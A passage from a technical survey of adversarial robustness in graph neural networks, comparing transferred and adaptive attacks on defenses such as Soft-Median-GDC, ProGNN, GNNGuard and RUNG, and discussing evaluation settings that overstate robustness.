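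**Soft-Median-GDC**, by Geisler and colleagues, replaces the average that a GCN takes over a node's neighbors. The idea goes back to *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (2020), in which Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann pointed out that a single extreme neighbor can move a mean arbitrarily far. They proved that a differentiable alternative, the Soft Medoid, can't be moved arbitrarily far if the attacker controls less than half of the total weight. This limits how far the hidden vector moves, but a small movement may still change a prediction. The condition also fails once the attacker can add enough neighbors to outweigh the existing ones, and Mujkanovic and colleagues allowed single-node attacks to change up to twice as many edges as the target had neighbors.

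The Soft Median finds the median of the neighbors' vectors, one entry at a time, and reduces each neighbor's weight exponentially with its distance from that median. If $c_j$ is the distance of neighbor $j$ and $\tau$ controls how quickly the weight falls, the new weight is proportional to

$$A_{ij}\,e^{-c_j/\tau}$$

In the toy example from the first section, the attacker adds two nodes at −3 to four neighbors at +1. The plain mean falls to −0.33 and the prediction flips. The median stays at +1, so the two new nodes are 4 away from it. With $\tau = 1$, each new node has 1.8% of an original neighbor's weight, and the weighted mean is 0.96.

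Before this step, the defense also replaces the graph's edges with weighted links based on random walks that return to their starting node with a probability of 15% at each step. It keeps only the 64 strongest links for each node, a hard cutoff of the kind described earlier, which Mujkanovic and colleagues removed during the search. The defense also calculates distances only between a node and its current neighbors, which leaves every other candidate without a gradient, so they calculated distances to all nodes instead. They started PGD from a strong attack on a GCN, but this was not enough for Meta-PGD, which they started from a strong attack on ProGNN.

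Deleting edges was unusually useful against this defense too. In single-node attacks, the added edges also tended to join similar nodes, which keeps the new neighbors close to the median. The pattern was weaker in global attacks. With more changes, an attacker can shift the median itself, and then the original neighbors start to look like outliers.

**ProGNN** learns a new graph while it trains. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, examined graphs that Metattack had changed and found that their adjacency matrices had a higher rank and that the new edges tended to join nodes with different features. Their defense therefore looks for a graph $S$ that minimizes

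$$\|A - S\|_F^2 + \alpha\|S\|_1 + \beta\|S\|_* + \lambda\,\text{tr}\big(X^\top \hat L X\big)$$

along with the usual training loss. The first term keeps $S$ close to the observed graph, and the second keeps it sparse. The third is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, which favors a low rank. The last term, in which $\hat L$ is a matrix computed from $S$ (its normalized Laplacian), penalizes edges between nodes with different features.

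This was one of the hardest defenses to attack, and Mujkanovic and colleagues report that they needed all of the following changes together. They left the nuclear norm out of the search because it takes a lot of computation and does not have a gradient everywhere, and leaving it out didn't weaken the attack. To keep PGD from overfitting to one random seed, they ran it on several trained copies of the model, picking one at random for each step. They restarted PGD when it got stuck at a low loss. Meta-PGD also stalled quickly, so they started it from a strong attack on a GCN.

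**RGCN** represents each node with a normal distribution instead of a single vector, and gives less weight to entries with high variance. A plain gradient attack worked well against it, but to differentiate through training, Mujkanovic and colleagues had to raise a small constant under a square root from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-2}$. This change lowers the root's steepest slope from 5,000 to 5.

**GRAND** blanks out the features of random nodes during training, spreads the remaining features through the graph, and trains an MLP to make similar predictions for different random versions of the features. To attack it through training, Mujkanovic and colleagues used one random version per training step to save memory, reused the random seed to make the search less noisy, and started Meta-PGD from an attack on ProGNN.

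For five of the seven defenses, attacks that left out some of these changes did less damage. The changes tested this way were the edge filter for Jaccard-GCN, the edge weights for SVD-GCN, the multiple seeds for ProGNN, and the choice of starting edges for GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC. This is good evidence that the changes were necessary, since otherwise a standard attack on the defended model would have found equally harmful edges.

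The study left out defenses based on adversarial training, in which the defender trains a model on attacked graphs. To poison such a model adaptively, an attacker would have to differentiate through a training run that contains many attacks, which takes a great deal of computation. Poisoning also undermines the defense, because the defender has to generate attacks around a graph that is already poisoned. Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest that training a model to keep its predictions consistent near that graph might even reinforce the poison.

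### How long the attacks took to build

Mujkanovic and colleagues took about half an hour to develop a first working attack on Jaccard-GCN and about three days for SVD-GCN. They do not give times for the other defenses because they developed many of the adjustments gradually and reused them across defenses. Günnemann, who worked on the study, had helped design both Nettack and Metattack, so a newcomer might well need longer. Still, a few days is little work compared with developing and publishing a new defense, which supports the team's view that designers should make a reasonable effort to break their own defenses.

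Most of the experiments ran within a few hours on ordinary graphics cards, though ProGNN and GRAND probably require several days.

### Graph transformers

Graph transformers create similar problems even without a defense. In most GNNs, a node receives information only from its neighbors, but in the transformers that Foth and colleagues studied, it can receive information from any other node. The network learns how much attention each node should give to each of the others. Because attention alone would ignore the edges, most designs add positional encodings, which describe a node's place in the graph. These might include its number of neighbors, its distance from other nodes or the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the edges.

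Many of these encodings don't work with the fractional edges that PGD and PRBCD search over, so Foth and colleagues built a relaxed copy of each model for the attack, following three principles:

1. The relaxed copy must give the same predictions as the original model on every ordinary graph.
2. Its output must change continuously between ordinary graphs and have a gradient almost everywhere.
3. It must not take much more time or memory than the original.

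The second principle allows occasional points without a gradient. Neural networks already contain many functions with such points, including ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and gradient descent trains these networks without difficulty.

Graphormer, one of the five models, shows how this works. It adds a learned vector $z_d$ to the features of every node with $d$ neighbors. Fractional edges can add up to a fractional count, so Foth and colleagues take a weighted average of the vectors for the two nearest whole numbers:

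$$\tilde z = (1 - \eta)\,z_d + \eta\,z_{d+1}$$

Here $d$ is the count rounded down and $\eta$ is the fraction left over. A node with 3.4 neighbors gets 0.6 times the vector for three neighbors plus 0.4 times the vector for four. If the count is a whole number, $\eta$ is zero and the model uses its original vector, as the first principle requires.

Graphormer also adjusts the attention between two nodes according to the number of steps between them. A low-weight candidate edge shouldn't count as a full shortcut, so the relaxed copy gives an edge of weight $p$ a length of $1/p$. If the shortest path between two nodes consists of one ordinary edge and one edge of weight 0.8, the distance is 1 + 1.25 = 2.25, and the model blends the attention adjustments for two and three steps in the proportions 0.75 and 0.25. However, a direct edge between two nodes that are five steps apart shortens the path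 only once its weight exceeds 0.2. Below that weight, the distances provide no gradient for the edge, though the neighbor counts still do.

The Spectral Attention Network (SAN) has separate attention rules for connected and unconnected pairs, so a pair would jump from one rule to the other as soon as an edge appeared. Foth and colleagues made the change gradual by multiplying each pair's contribution by its edge probability. If $w_{ij}$ is the raw attention score and $p_{ij}$ the probability, the attention between connected nodes becomes

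$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{p_{ij}\,e^{w_{ij}}}{\sum_k p_{ik}\,e^{w_{ik}}}$$

The rule for unconnected pairs uses $1 - p_{ij}$ in the same way. SAN also takes eigenvectors as inputs. Foth and colleagues used a first-order formula to estimate how these would change, instead of differentiating the decomposition, much as Mujkanovic and colleagues had done for SVD-GCN.

These solutions covered most of the remaining models. GPS uses similar eigenvector encodings, and Polynormer, which has no positional encodings, needed only the attention formula. GRIT encodes a graph with random-walk probabilities, which can already be computed with fractional edges, so it needed no changes.

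#### Datasets and attacks

Foth and colleagues ran evasion attacks on four datasets. CLUSTER consists of computer-generated graphs with six groups of nodes. The model is given the label of one node per group and classifies the rest. In Reddit Threads, the model uses only the pattern of replies to predict whether a conversation is a discussion. The other two datasets test fake news detection, with political stories in politifact and celebrity stories in gossipcop. Each of their graphs is a tree of the accounts that shared a story.

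On the news graphs, Foth and colleagues used a node injection attack. The attacker could not change the existing shares but could add accounts from other graphs in the dataset, as if those users had also shared the story. This attack needed another relaxation, because an added account may be only partly connected during the search. They gave each account a probability of belonging to the graph, calculated from its possible links. An account with two candidate links of probability 0.5, both to existing members, would have a probability of 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The model then scales the account's influence by this probability.

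The result for each model and budget was the lowest accuracy from nine attacks. These included a single random change to the graph, a random search with as many model evaluations as the adaptive attack, a PRBCD attack transferred from a GCN, and PRBCD on the relaxed model. The adaptive attacks were also transferred from one transformer to another.

The table gives accuracies in percent for the three transformers on which the relaxations were tested separately. The adaptive column shows accuracy under the attack that uses all the relaxations together. The budget is a share of the graph's edges.

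| Dataset and budget | Model | Clean | Random | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLUSTER, 1% | Graphormer | 77.9 | 66.5 | 52.6 |
| | GRIT | 79.0 | 69.1 | 44.1 |
| | SAN | 76.1 | 65.7 | 54.0 |
| politifact, 10% | Graphormer | 92.0 | 85.0 | 67.0 |
| | GRIT | 98.0 | 76.0 | 34.5 |
| | SAN | 86.0 | 86.0 | 83.5 |
| gossipcop, 10% | Graphormer | 98.0 | 61.5 | 38.0 |
| | GRIT | 84.0 | 82.0 | 75.0 |
| | SAN | 98.0 | 87.5 | 91.5 |

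The adaptive attack was much stronger than the random baseline in most rows. On politifact, random changes left GRIT at 76.0%, while the adaptive attack reduced it to 34.5%. Foth and colleagues found that changing only 2% of the edges on the news graphs can halve a model's accuracy. The average gossipcop tree has 58 nodes and therefore 57 edges, so a 2% budget allows about one added account. On the larger politifact trees, it allows two or three.

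#### Random and transferred attacks

Random changes worked fairly well on CLUSTER because each group has only one labeled node, so an attacker can do great damage by changing that node's edges. This weakness has little to do with transformers. Most of the adaptive attack's changes involved the labeled nodes, and when Foth and colleagues protected those nodes' edges, GRIT's accuracy under the adaptive attack at a 1% budget rose from 44.1% to 65.3%. Attacks transferred well between models on this dataset, probably because the labeled nodes are a weak point for all of them. The adaptive attacks were still the strongest except at the smallest budgets.

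On Reddit Threads, random attacks never worked well, while the adaptive attacks brought most models close to 0% at budgets of up to 80% of the edges. SAN was the exception, as the attack transferred from a GCN did more damage to it than the adaptive attack did. Foth and colleagues suggest that their approximation of the eigenvectors may have added noise to the gradients or made the search harder.

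The results for SAN on the news graphs suggest the same thing. On gossipcop, the random baseline left its accuracy at 87.5% and the adaptive attack left it at 91.5%. Foth and colleagues tested only 50 graphs, so the difference is two graphs and could easily be chance, but an effective adaptive attack should have lowered accuracy clearly more than the random baseline did. On politifact, using only the probabilities of the added accounts lowered SAN's accuracy to 77.0%, compared with 83.5% when the attack used all the relaxations. Foth and colleagues call SAN surprisingly robust on these datasets. Some of that robustness may be real, but a better attack might remove much of it.

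Adding relaxations did not reliably strengthen the attack on the other models either. For Graphormer on gossipcop, the account probabilities alone lowered accuracy to 38.5%, almost as far as all the relaxations together. Without them, the attack only lowered it to 53.5%. Foth and colleagues recommend trying the relaxations individually, and a tester can then keep the lowest accuracy.

On gossipcop, attacks computed on one transformer transferred better to another transformer than attacks computed on a GCN did. In some cases, the best of these transferred attacks beat the adaptive attack on the target model, though the tester had to generate several adaptive attacks to find it. The transformers were more robust than the older GNNs at small budgets on CLUSTER, but a GCN was considerably more robust than some transformers on the news graphs, so the study does not support a general ranking of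 the two groups.

#### Training on the attacks

A defender can also use a relaxed model's gradients to generate attacks during training. Foth and colleagues did this for adversarial training on the news graphs. For each batch of graphs, they alternated several times between improving the attack by one step and updating the model's weights on the attacked graphs. This takes less computation than running a complete attack before every update, but the model still has to process each graph separately and recalculate its positional encodings after every change. The method needs at least twice as many model evaluations as normal training, multiplied by the number of graphs in a batch.

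Graphormer had been one of the least robust models, but adversarial training improved it substantially on both news datasets. It ended up far ahead of a GCN trained the same way, which gained little. Foth and colleagues attribute this to the transformer's flexibility, since it can learn to give less weight to suspicious accounts, while a GCN combines the vectors of each node's neighbors using weights fixed by the graph.

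They report these gains only in charts, and they trained and tested the models with the same type of attack. Graphormer may have become more robust in general, or it may have learned to resist only the accounts that PRBCD tends to choose. Repeating all six steps to design an attack for the newly trained model would help distinguish these explanations.

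## The same defenses under transferred and adaptive attacks

Measuring how far a transfer test overstates robustness requires running transfer and adaptive attacks on the same defended models. Mujkanovic and colleagues did this for the seven defenses they had built adaptive attacks for. They sorted the 49 defenses in their survey into categories and generally chose one from each, preferring highly cited work with public code. They fixed the list before running any experiments and reported the results for all seven, so they did not select only defenses that broke.

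### How the paired comparison worked

The experiments used two citation graphs. Cora-ML has 2,485 papers and 5,069 edges, and Citeseer has 2,110 papers and 3,668 edges. Mujkanovic and colleagues randomly split each graph's nodes five times, with 10% for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing.

Global attacks could change up to 15% of the edges, or about 760 on Cora-ML. Local attacks targeted 120 nodes per split, with 20 drawn from each of six groups based on number of neighbors: 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 to 10, and 15 to 25. The budget for each local attack went up to 200% of the target's neighbor count.

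For the transfer test, they attacked an ordinary GCN with commonly used settings and applied the changed graph to each defense. The local version always used Nettack. In the global version, they ran several attacks on the GCN and transferred whichever lowered its accuracy most at each budget. Most papers transfer a single attack, so this test was probably slightly harder than usual. For the adaptive test, they recorded each defense's lowest accuracy under the attacks fitted to it and the best attacks on the other models, though the latter seldom lowered it further.

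Many of the defenses did badly with their designers' hyperparameters (settings not learned in training, such as layer width), which the designers had mostly chosen using non-adaptive attacks. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore looked for settings that made each defense more robust to adaptive attacks without lowering its clean accuracy. The new settings helped most of the defenses substantially, but did not improve much on the defaults for GNNGuard, or for Soft-Median-GDC on Cora-ML.

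They retuned the undefended GCN in the same way, for example by widening its hidden layer from 16 to 64 entries. Otherwise a defense might have beaten the baseline only because of more careful tuning.

### Summarizing a curve as an area

Each test produces a curve of accuracy against budget, and two curves can cross, so the better model may depend on the budget. Mujkanovic and colleagues summarize a global attack's curve with the relative area under the curve (RAUC). If $c(b)$ is the model's accuracy at budget $b$ and $a_{\text{MLP}}$ is the accuracy of the MLP baseline, then

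$$\text{RAUC}(c) = \int_0^{b_0} \big(c(b) - a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\,db$$

where $b_0$ is the budget at which the curve falls to the baseline. Beyond that point a defender would do better to throw the graph away, so the area stops there. They rescale the result so that an MLP scores 0% and a model that never makes a mistake scores 100%.

Suppose a defended model has a clean accuracy of 85% and the MLP baseline scores 65%. Under a transferred attack, the model's accuracy falls linearly and reaches 65% at a budget of 20%. The area between the accuracy curve and the baseline is a triangle 20 points high and 20 wide, which gives 200 before rescaling. Under an adaptive attack, accuracy falls linearly to 65% at a budget of 10%, and the area is 100. The RAUC is half as large under the adaptive attack, although accuracy at a 5% budget is only five points lower, at 75% instead of 80%.

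The measure also penalizes a defense that sacrifices clean accuracy for stability. A model that starts at 75% accuracy and falls to 65% at a budget of 20% also has an area of 100, even though it loses accuracy half as fast as the model under the transferred attack.

Local attacks broke nearly every target node within the 200% budget, so Mujkanovic and colleagues measured these attacks by the area under the curve (AUC) without subtracting a baseline.

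### Results for the seven defenses

On average, the area was 40% smaller under adaptive attacks than under transferred ones, with similar results on Citeseer and Cora-ML. The reduction was statistically significant at the 5% level in 85% of cases.

Under global attacks, almost half of the defenses were less accurate than the undefended GCN, and most of the others were about as accurate. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some advantage over the GCN in some settings, but less than their designers had reported.

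Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked SVD-GCN on Cora-ML with a budget of 2.5% of the edges for poisoning and 5% for evasion. Its accuracy fell to 24% in one of these settings and 9% in the other. Random guessing among the seven classes would score about 14%.

Some defenses did much better on one graph than on the other. GRAND, for example, was a good choice on Citeseer but weaker on Cora-ML. Local attacks were also harder to defend against on Cora-ML. Since most designers had developed their defenses on just these two graphs, Mujkanovic and colleagues ask whether robustness might be even worse on other graphs.

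Mujkanovic and colleagues also found no trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, unlike earlier research on images. Models with higher clean accuracy also had higher RAUC. But part of this correlation is built into the measure, because the curve starts at the clean accuracy. In the example above, raising the whole transfer curve by two points moves the crossing from a 20% budget to 22% and increases the area from 200 to 242, a 21% gain, even though the model loses accuracy exactly as fast as before. The result is still good evidence that these defenses did not have to sacrifice accuracy to become more robust, though they allow that stronger defenses might.

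### What the 40% measures

The 40% is a relative fall in area, not a loss of 40 percentage points of accuracy. As the straight-line example shows, the area can fall by a large amount even when accuracy at a small budget differs only modestly.

The figure is also an average over very different defenses. If SVD-GCN lost all of its area in a setting where the seven defenses averaged a 40% fall, the other six would have averaged 30%. The figure therefore can't serve as a correction factor for a new defense, because a tenth of that defense's measured robustness might be spurious, or almost all of it.

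Mujkanovic and colleagues write that the original papers' robustness claims are roughly 40% too optimistic. But they measured the gap between two tests of their own, which used the same data splits and retuned defenses. The original papers used other splits, budgets and settings, and often weaker attacks, so the error in any one published number could be larger or smaller. The 40% figure also doesn't measure how much further a better attack could reduce robustness.

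### Comparing two upper bounds

Ranking a GCN against a defense means comparing two upper bounds on robustness, so the ranking could be wrong if one bound is much looser than the other.

Mujkanovic and colleagues answer that the GCN's bound is probably tighter, because several groups had already designed attacks specifically for GCNs, while the attacks on the defenses were new. Any error in the comparison should therefore favor the defenses. Suppose a GCN scores 70% and a defense 68%. If the defense's score is inflated at least as much as the GCN's, the defense is less robust. But suppose the defense scores 73%. If its score is inflated by five points and the GCN's by one, the true values are 68% for the defense and 69% for the GCN, so the defense only appears more robust.

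The finding that many defenses are no better than a GCN is therefore better supported than the finding that GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC sometimes are. It still depends on a judgment about the attacks, because nobody knows how far either bound is from the true accuracy. When the difference is small, only a proven lower bound on the GCN's accuracy could settle the ranking. SVD-GCN's ranking is much clearer, since it could be wrong only if an undiscovered attack could also reduce the GCN's accuracy to about 9% or 24% at the same budget.

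### A second comparison with newer defenses

In *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) retested most of the same defenses, along with several newer ones and their own design, RUNG. They followed the earlier study's data splits and tuning, and ran PGD directly on each model.

Among the newer defenses, GARNET rebuilds the graph at a reduced rank, HANG and GraphCON use differential equations to model how information flows between nodes, and TWIRLS reduces the influence of neighbors that differ from a node. A variant, TWIRLS-T, also cuts off very different neighbors. APPNP is an undefended network that runs an MLP on each node's features and then spreads the results through the graph. SoftMedian is the median-based averaging step of Soft-Median-GDC.

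The table shows the percentage of target nodes each model classified correctly on Cora-ML under adaptive local evasion attacks. The budget is a share of the target's neighbors.

| Model | Clean | 20% | 100% | 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.7 | 40.7 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| ProGNN | 84.7 | 47.3 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 81.3 | 46.0 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| RGCN | 84.6 | 46.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| GRAND | 84.0 | 47.3 | 7.3 | 0.0 |
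| GNNGuard | 82.7 | 44.0 | 14.0 | 2.0 |
| APPNP | 84.7 | 50.0 | 14.0 | 0.7 |
| EvenNet | 83.4 | 64.8 | 29.5 | 1.1 |
| TWIRLS | 83.3 | 71.3 | 36.0 | 12.0 |
| NoisyGNN | 82.5 | 57.4 | 36.1 | 4.1 |
| HANG | 83.1 | 71.2 | 39.5 | 5.6 |
| GraphCON | 81.3 | 67.3 | 41.3 | 2.3 |
| GARNET | 82.4 | 70.9 | 42.7 | 9.6 |
| SoftMedian | 80.0 | 72.7 | 46.7 | 8.7 |
| TWIRLS-T | 82.0 | 70.7 | 54.7 | 40.7 |
| RUNG | 84.0 | 75.3 | 70.7 | 69.3 |
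| MLP baseline | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 |

At a 100% budget, five of the older defenses scored between 4% and 14%, and undefended APPNP did as well as the best of them. The newer defenses did much better, but at 200% only TWIRLS-T and RUNG stayed above 12%.

No network that uses edges beat the MLP baseline at 100%. RUNG came within two points of it, a gap much smaller than RUNG's variation of about 11 points between splits. RUNG's 24-point lead over SoftMedian is less likely to be due to chance.

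### Transferred and adaptive results side by side

Hou and colleagues also ran transferred and adaptive global evasion attacks, using a two-layer GCN as the surrogate model for the transferred ones. The accuracies are percentages on Cora-ML at two attack budgets. The MLP baseline scored 65.0% in these tests.

| Model | Transferred, 5% | Adaptive, 5% | Transferred, 20% | Adaptive, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
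| GCN | 76.0 | 75.3 | 62.1 | 60.9 |
| RGCN | 77.7 | 75.0 | 64.4 | 59.8 |
| ProGNN | 77.8 | 76.5 | 64.8 | 63.0 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 77.8 | 73.9 | 68.4 | 60.0 |
| GRAND | 80.2 | 76.2 | 70.0 | 61.6 |
| GNNGuard | 79.9 | 74.6 | 74.8 | 63.1 |
| SoftMedian | 81.8 | 78.6 | 73.0 | 69.5 |
| TWIRLS | 81.5 | 77.3 | 76.8 | 66.9 |
| RUNG | 83.7 | 78.9 | 81.3 | 71.8 |

The GCN row is a useful control because the surrogate and target models are both GCNs, so the transferred attack lacks little more than the target's exact weights. The GCN's accuracy was only 0.7 points higher under the transferred attack than under the adaptive one at the 5% budget, and 1.2 points higher at 20%. For GNNGuard, the differences were 5.3 and 11.7 points, so most of that gap must come from the defense rather than from unknown weights.

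At a 5% budget, every defense beat the GCN under the transferred attack, but RGCN, Jaccard-GCN and GNNGuard did worse than it under the adaptive attack. The ranking of the defenses also changed. At a 20% budget, GNNGuard led SoftMedian by 1.8 points under the transferred attack and trailed it by 6.4 points under the adaptive attack.

Connecting these figures with straight lines, up to the 15% budget, gives a rough estimate of each model's area above the MLP baseline. GNNGuard's area is 42% smaller under the adaptive attack than under the transferred one, close to the average reduction in the earlier study. Its area is 57% larger than the GCN's under the transferred attack but about 1% smaller under the adaptive one. RUNG's area shrinks by 29% under the adaptive attack but is still about 55% larger than the GCN's.

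On Citeseer, a transferred attack with a budget of 40% of the edges barely lowered RUNG's accuracy, from 74.3% on the clean graph to 74.1%. An adaptive attack with the same budget lowered it to 65.3%, below the MLP baseline's 67.7%.

### Why median-like defenses fail at large budgets

SoftMedian and TWIRLS lost accuracy in a similar way despite their different architectures. A third defense, ElasticGNN, did the same in a preliminary test. Hou and colleagues explain the similarity by showing that all three approximately solve the same problem.

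Many GNN layers can be seen as choosing vectors for the nodes so that connected nodes end up similar. Let $y$ be the distance between the vectors of two connected nodes, scaled by their neighbor counts. A GCN in effect penalizes $y^2$, whose slope is $2y$, so the most distant neighbors pull hardest on a node. The three defenses approximately penalize $y$ itself, as a median does, so the slope is 1 at every distance and an extreme neighbor pulls no harder than a moderately different one.

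But each bad neighbor still pulls on the estimate, and if an attacker adds many on the same side, their effects add up to a shift that Hou and colleagues call an estimation bias. For example, a node whose neighbors score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 has a median of 2. Adding one neighbor at −100 moves the median to 1.5, a second moves it to 1, a third to 0.5 and a fourth to 0. The mean would drop to −15 after the first. With a fifth, half of the neighbors are the attacker's, and the median falls to −50, halfway between 0 and −100.

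Under local attacks, SoftMedian's accuracy declined steadily from 72.7% at a 20% budget to 46.7% at 100%, where an attacker who only adds edges controls half of the target's neighborhood. It then fell to 8.0% at 150%. The gradual decline looks like accumulating bias, while the sudden drop looks more like the breakdown that any median suffers when too many of its inputs are corrupted.

### How RUNG works

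RUNG, short for Robust Unbiased Aggregation, uses a penalty that stops growing once two nodes are far enough apart. Statisticians call it the minimax concave penalty:

$$\rho_\gamma(y) = \begin{cases} y - \dfrac{y^2}{2\gamma} & \text{if } y < \gamma \\[2mm] \dfrac{\gamma}{2} & \text{if } y \ge \gamma \end{cases}$$

Its slope is $1 - y/\gamma$ up to the threshold $\gamma$ and zero beyond it. Neighbors close to the estimate therefore influence it almost as they would a median, while those farther away than $\gamma$ have no influence. In the example above, with $\gamma = 10$, the neighbors at −100 would have no effect on an estimate that starts at 2.

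The network first runs an MLP on each node's features, which gives a starting vector $f_i^{(0)}$. It then looks for vectors that minimize the total penalty over all edges while staying close to the starting vectors:

$$\min_F \sum_{(i,j)} \rho_\gamma\!\left(\left\|\frac{f_i}{\sqrt{d_i}} - \frac{f_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\|\right) + \lambda \sum_i \left\|f_i - f_i^{(0)}\right\|^2$$

Here $d_i$ is the neighbor count of node $i$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly a node holds on to its starting vector. RUNG approaches the minimum in ten steps, each of which acts as a layer of the network. In every layer, it recalculates a weight for each edge from the current distance $y_{ij}$ between the two nodes:

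$$W_{ij} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{2y_{ij}} - \frac{1}{2\gamma}\right)$$

With $\gamma = 3$, the value Hou and colleagues used for their reported results, an edge across a distance of 1 has a weight of 0.33 and an edge across a distance of 2 has a weight of 0.08. At 3 or more, the weight is zero and the edge drops out. The new vector of node $i$ is a blend of its neighbors and its own starting vector:

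$$f_i^{(k+1)} = \frac{\sum_j W_{ij}\, f_j^{(k)}/\sqrt{d_i d_j} + \lambda f_i^{(0)}}{\sum_j W_{ij}/d_i + \lambda}$$

Hou and colleagues proved that no step of this kind can increase the total being minimized, so there is no step size to tune. The amount of computation in a layer grows in proportion to the numbers of nodes and edges, as in a GCN.

If all of a node's edges drop out, the formula returns $f_i^{(0)}$, the output of the MLP. This probably explains why RUNG's accuracy leveled off near the MLP baseline under heavy attack. It also explains how RUNG could score 69.3% at a 200% budget, when two-thirds of a target's neighbors may be hostile. A median of the neighbors alone would fail under those conditions, but RUNG also uses the node's own features.

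#### Evidence for the explanation

The variant RUNG-ℓ1 is the cleanest test of the bias account, because it differs from RUNG only in using the plain penalty $y$. In the local attacks on Cora-ML, RUNG-ℓ1 scored 72.7% at a 20% budget, compared with 75.3% for RUNG, but at 200% it scored only 14.0%, compared with 69.3% for RUNG. On Citeseer, RUNG-ℓ1 did better than RUNG at the smaller budgets (75.3% compared with 70.7% at a 20% budget) but much worse at 200%.

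The same pattern appeared on the large ogbn-arxiv graph under PRBCD. With 1% of the edges changed, RUNG and RUNG-ℓ1 scored within half a point of each other. With 10% changed, RUNG scored 61.2% and RUNG-ℓ1 scored 49.6%, about the same as SoftMedian. The new penalty therefore seems to help mainly when the attacker has a large budget, as the theory predicts. However, a cutoff like RUNG's can also hide edges that would help the attacker from a gradient search.

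RUNG also led the attacks to choose different edges, mostly between nodes with small feature differences. These edges stay under the threshold but do less damage.

The architecture matters at least as much as the penalty. When Hou and colleagues put the new penalty into a GCN, its accuracy under a 20% global attack on Cora-ML was 64.3%, compared with 71.8% for RUNG and 68.1% for RUNG-ℓ1. A GCN multiplies the vectors by a new set of weights in every layer, so two nodes that looked very different in the first layer may look similar in the second, and the penalty can then miss a suspicious edge between them. RUNG instead finishes all its learned transformations before any information moves along the edges.

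RUNG had a similar lead in other tests. Under poisoning attacks at a 20% budget on Cora-ML, it reached 71.5% accuracy, against 67.8% for SoftMedian and 60.7% for a GCN. Adversarial training raised its accuracy under the 20% evasion attack from 71.8% to 77.3%. In a test on Citeseer, the attacker added 100 new nodes to the graph instead of changing existing edges. RUNG's accuracy fell from 75.7% to 51.1%, still well ahead of SoftMedian at 38.9% and a GCN at 28.1%.

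### Later tests of the same defenses

The benchmark by Ngo and colleagues is the closest recent counterpart to these comparisons, though it relies mainly on transferred attacks. It ranks GNNGuard as the most effective defense on three citation graphs. In its evasion tests, GNNGuard misclassified an average of 5% of the target nodes when the attacker could change one edge per node. In the adaptive tests by Hou and colleagues, GNNGuard misclassified 56% at a budget of 20%, which amounts to one edge for a node with five neighbors. The two studies chose their target nodes differently, but a gap this wide suggests that much of GNNGuard's high ranking comes from the type of attack.

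Ngo and colleagues also ran PRBCD directly on RGCN. On one of the citation graphs, with two edge changes per node, the direct attack fooled the model on 49.3% of the nodes, while the attack computed on a surrogate fooled it on 58.0%. An attacker with access to RGCN could have used the edge changes found on the surrogate, so the direct search must have missed better attacks. Small differences between direct and transferred attacks are therefore weak evidence that transfer tests are good enough.

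RUNG did well in the same benchmark on Chameleon and Squirrel, two graphs of linked Wikipedia pages. With one edge changed per node, none of the seven evasion attacks fooled it on more than 2.7% of the nodes, while the strongest fooled a GCN on 69.9%. Poisoning was more effective against RUNG, fooling it on up to 20.5% of the nodes.

*Hierarchical Uncertainty-Aware Graph Neural Network* (2025) uses RUNG as a baseline for a new model, HU-GNN, which lowers the influence of signals it estimates to be unreliable. After Metattack changed 5% of the edges in Cora, HU-GNN scored 80.6%, RUNG 75.5% and a GCN 55.3%. The paper describes its results as resilience to adaptive attacks, but Metattack in its usual form is a transfer attack.

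*GPromptShield* uses an easier test, running its defense on the attacked graphs that Mujkanovic and colleagues released, about 2,700 with budgets from 0% to 15%. Each graph came from an attack designed for one particular model, so for any new defense this is again a transfer test, though a more varied one than Nettack alone. Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend it only as a minimum. They point out that SVD-GCN, the defense that broke most completely, would partly pass if the collection left out the graphs designed to attack it.

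## Test settings that overstate robustness under any attack

Stronger attacks tighten the upper bound on a model's robustness, but they can't correct a flawed test setting. Even an attacker who always found the worst edge changes within the budget would produce a misleading score if the model had already seen the clean test graph, or if the budget allowed changes that should alter the model's answer.

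### Transductive and inductive settings

In the transductive setting, the training graph contains the test nodes with their features and edges, but without their labels. Kipf and Welling's experiment on Cora uses this setting. In the inductive setting, the test nodes and their edges join the graph only after training, as new papers join a citation database.

The transductive setting suits a fixed graph with missing labels. It also suits poisoning attacks, because the model is never trained on the clean graph. But it overstates robustness to evasion attacks, because the model has already been trained on the clean graph.

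### Perfect robustness by memorization

*Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, by a team at the Technical University of Munich, shows how far a model could exploit this combination. Take any trained network $f_\theta$ and store the clean training graph $A$ alongside it. At test time, throw away whatever graph $A'$ arrives and use the stored one:

$$\tilde f_\theta(A', X) = f_\theta(A, X)$$

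Write $\text{err}$ for the share of test nodes that a model misclassifies on the clean graph, and $\text{err}_{\text{adv}}$ for the share it misclassifies on the worst graph within the budget. The modified model gives the same predictions on every graph, so

$$\text{err}_{\text{adv}}(\tilde f_\theta) = \text{err}(\tilde f_\theta) = \text{err}(f_\theta)$$

This is the paper's Proposition 1. A GCN with 80% clean accuracy would keep that accuracy at any attack budget. An adaptive attack can't expose the trick because no edge change lowers the model's accuracy.

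Proposition 2 concerns adversarial training on attacked graphs, which aims to minimize the worst-case error. An attacker is always free to change nothing, so $\text{err}(f_\theta) \le \text{err}_{\text{adv}}(f_\theta)$ for every choice of weights. Let $\theta^*$ be the weights with the lowest clean error. Then

$$\text{err}_{\text{adv}}(\tilde f_{\theta^*}) = \min_\theta \text{err}(f_\theta) \le \min_\theta \text{err}_{\text{adv}}(f_\theta)$$

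Ordinary training plus a stored graph therefore does at least as well as the best possible adversarial training, even though the model has not learned to resist attacks.

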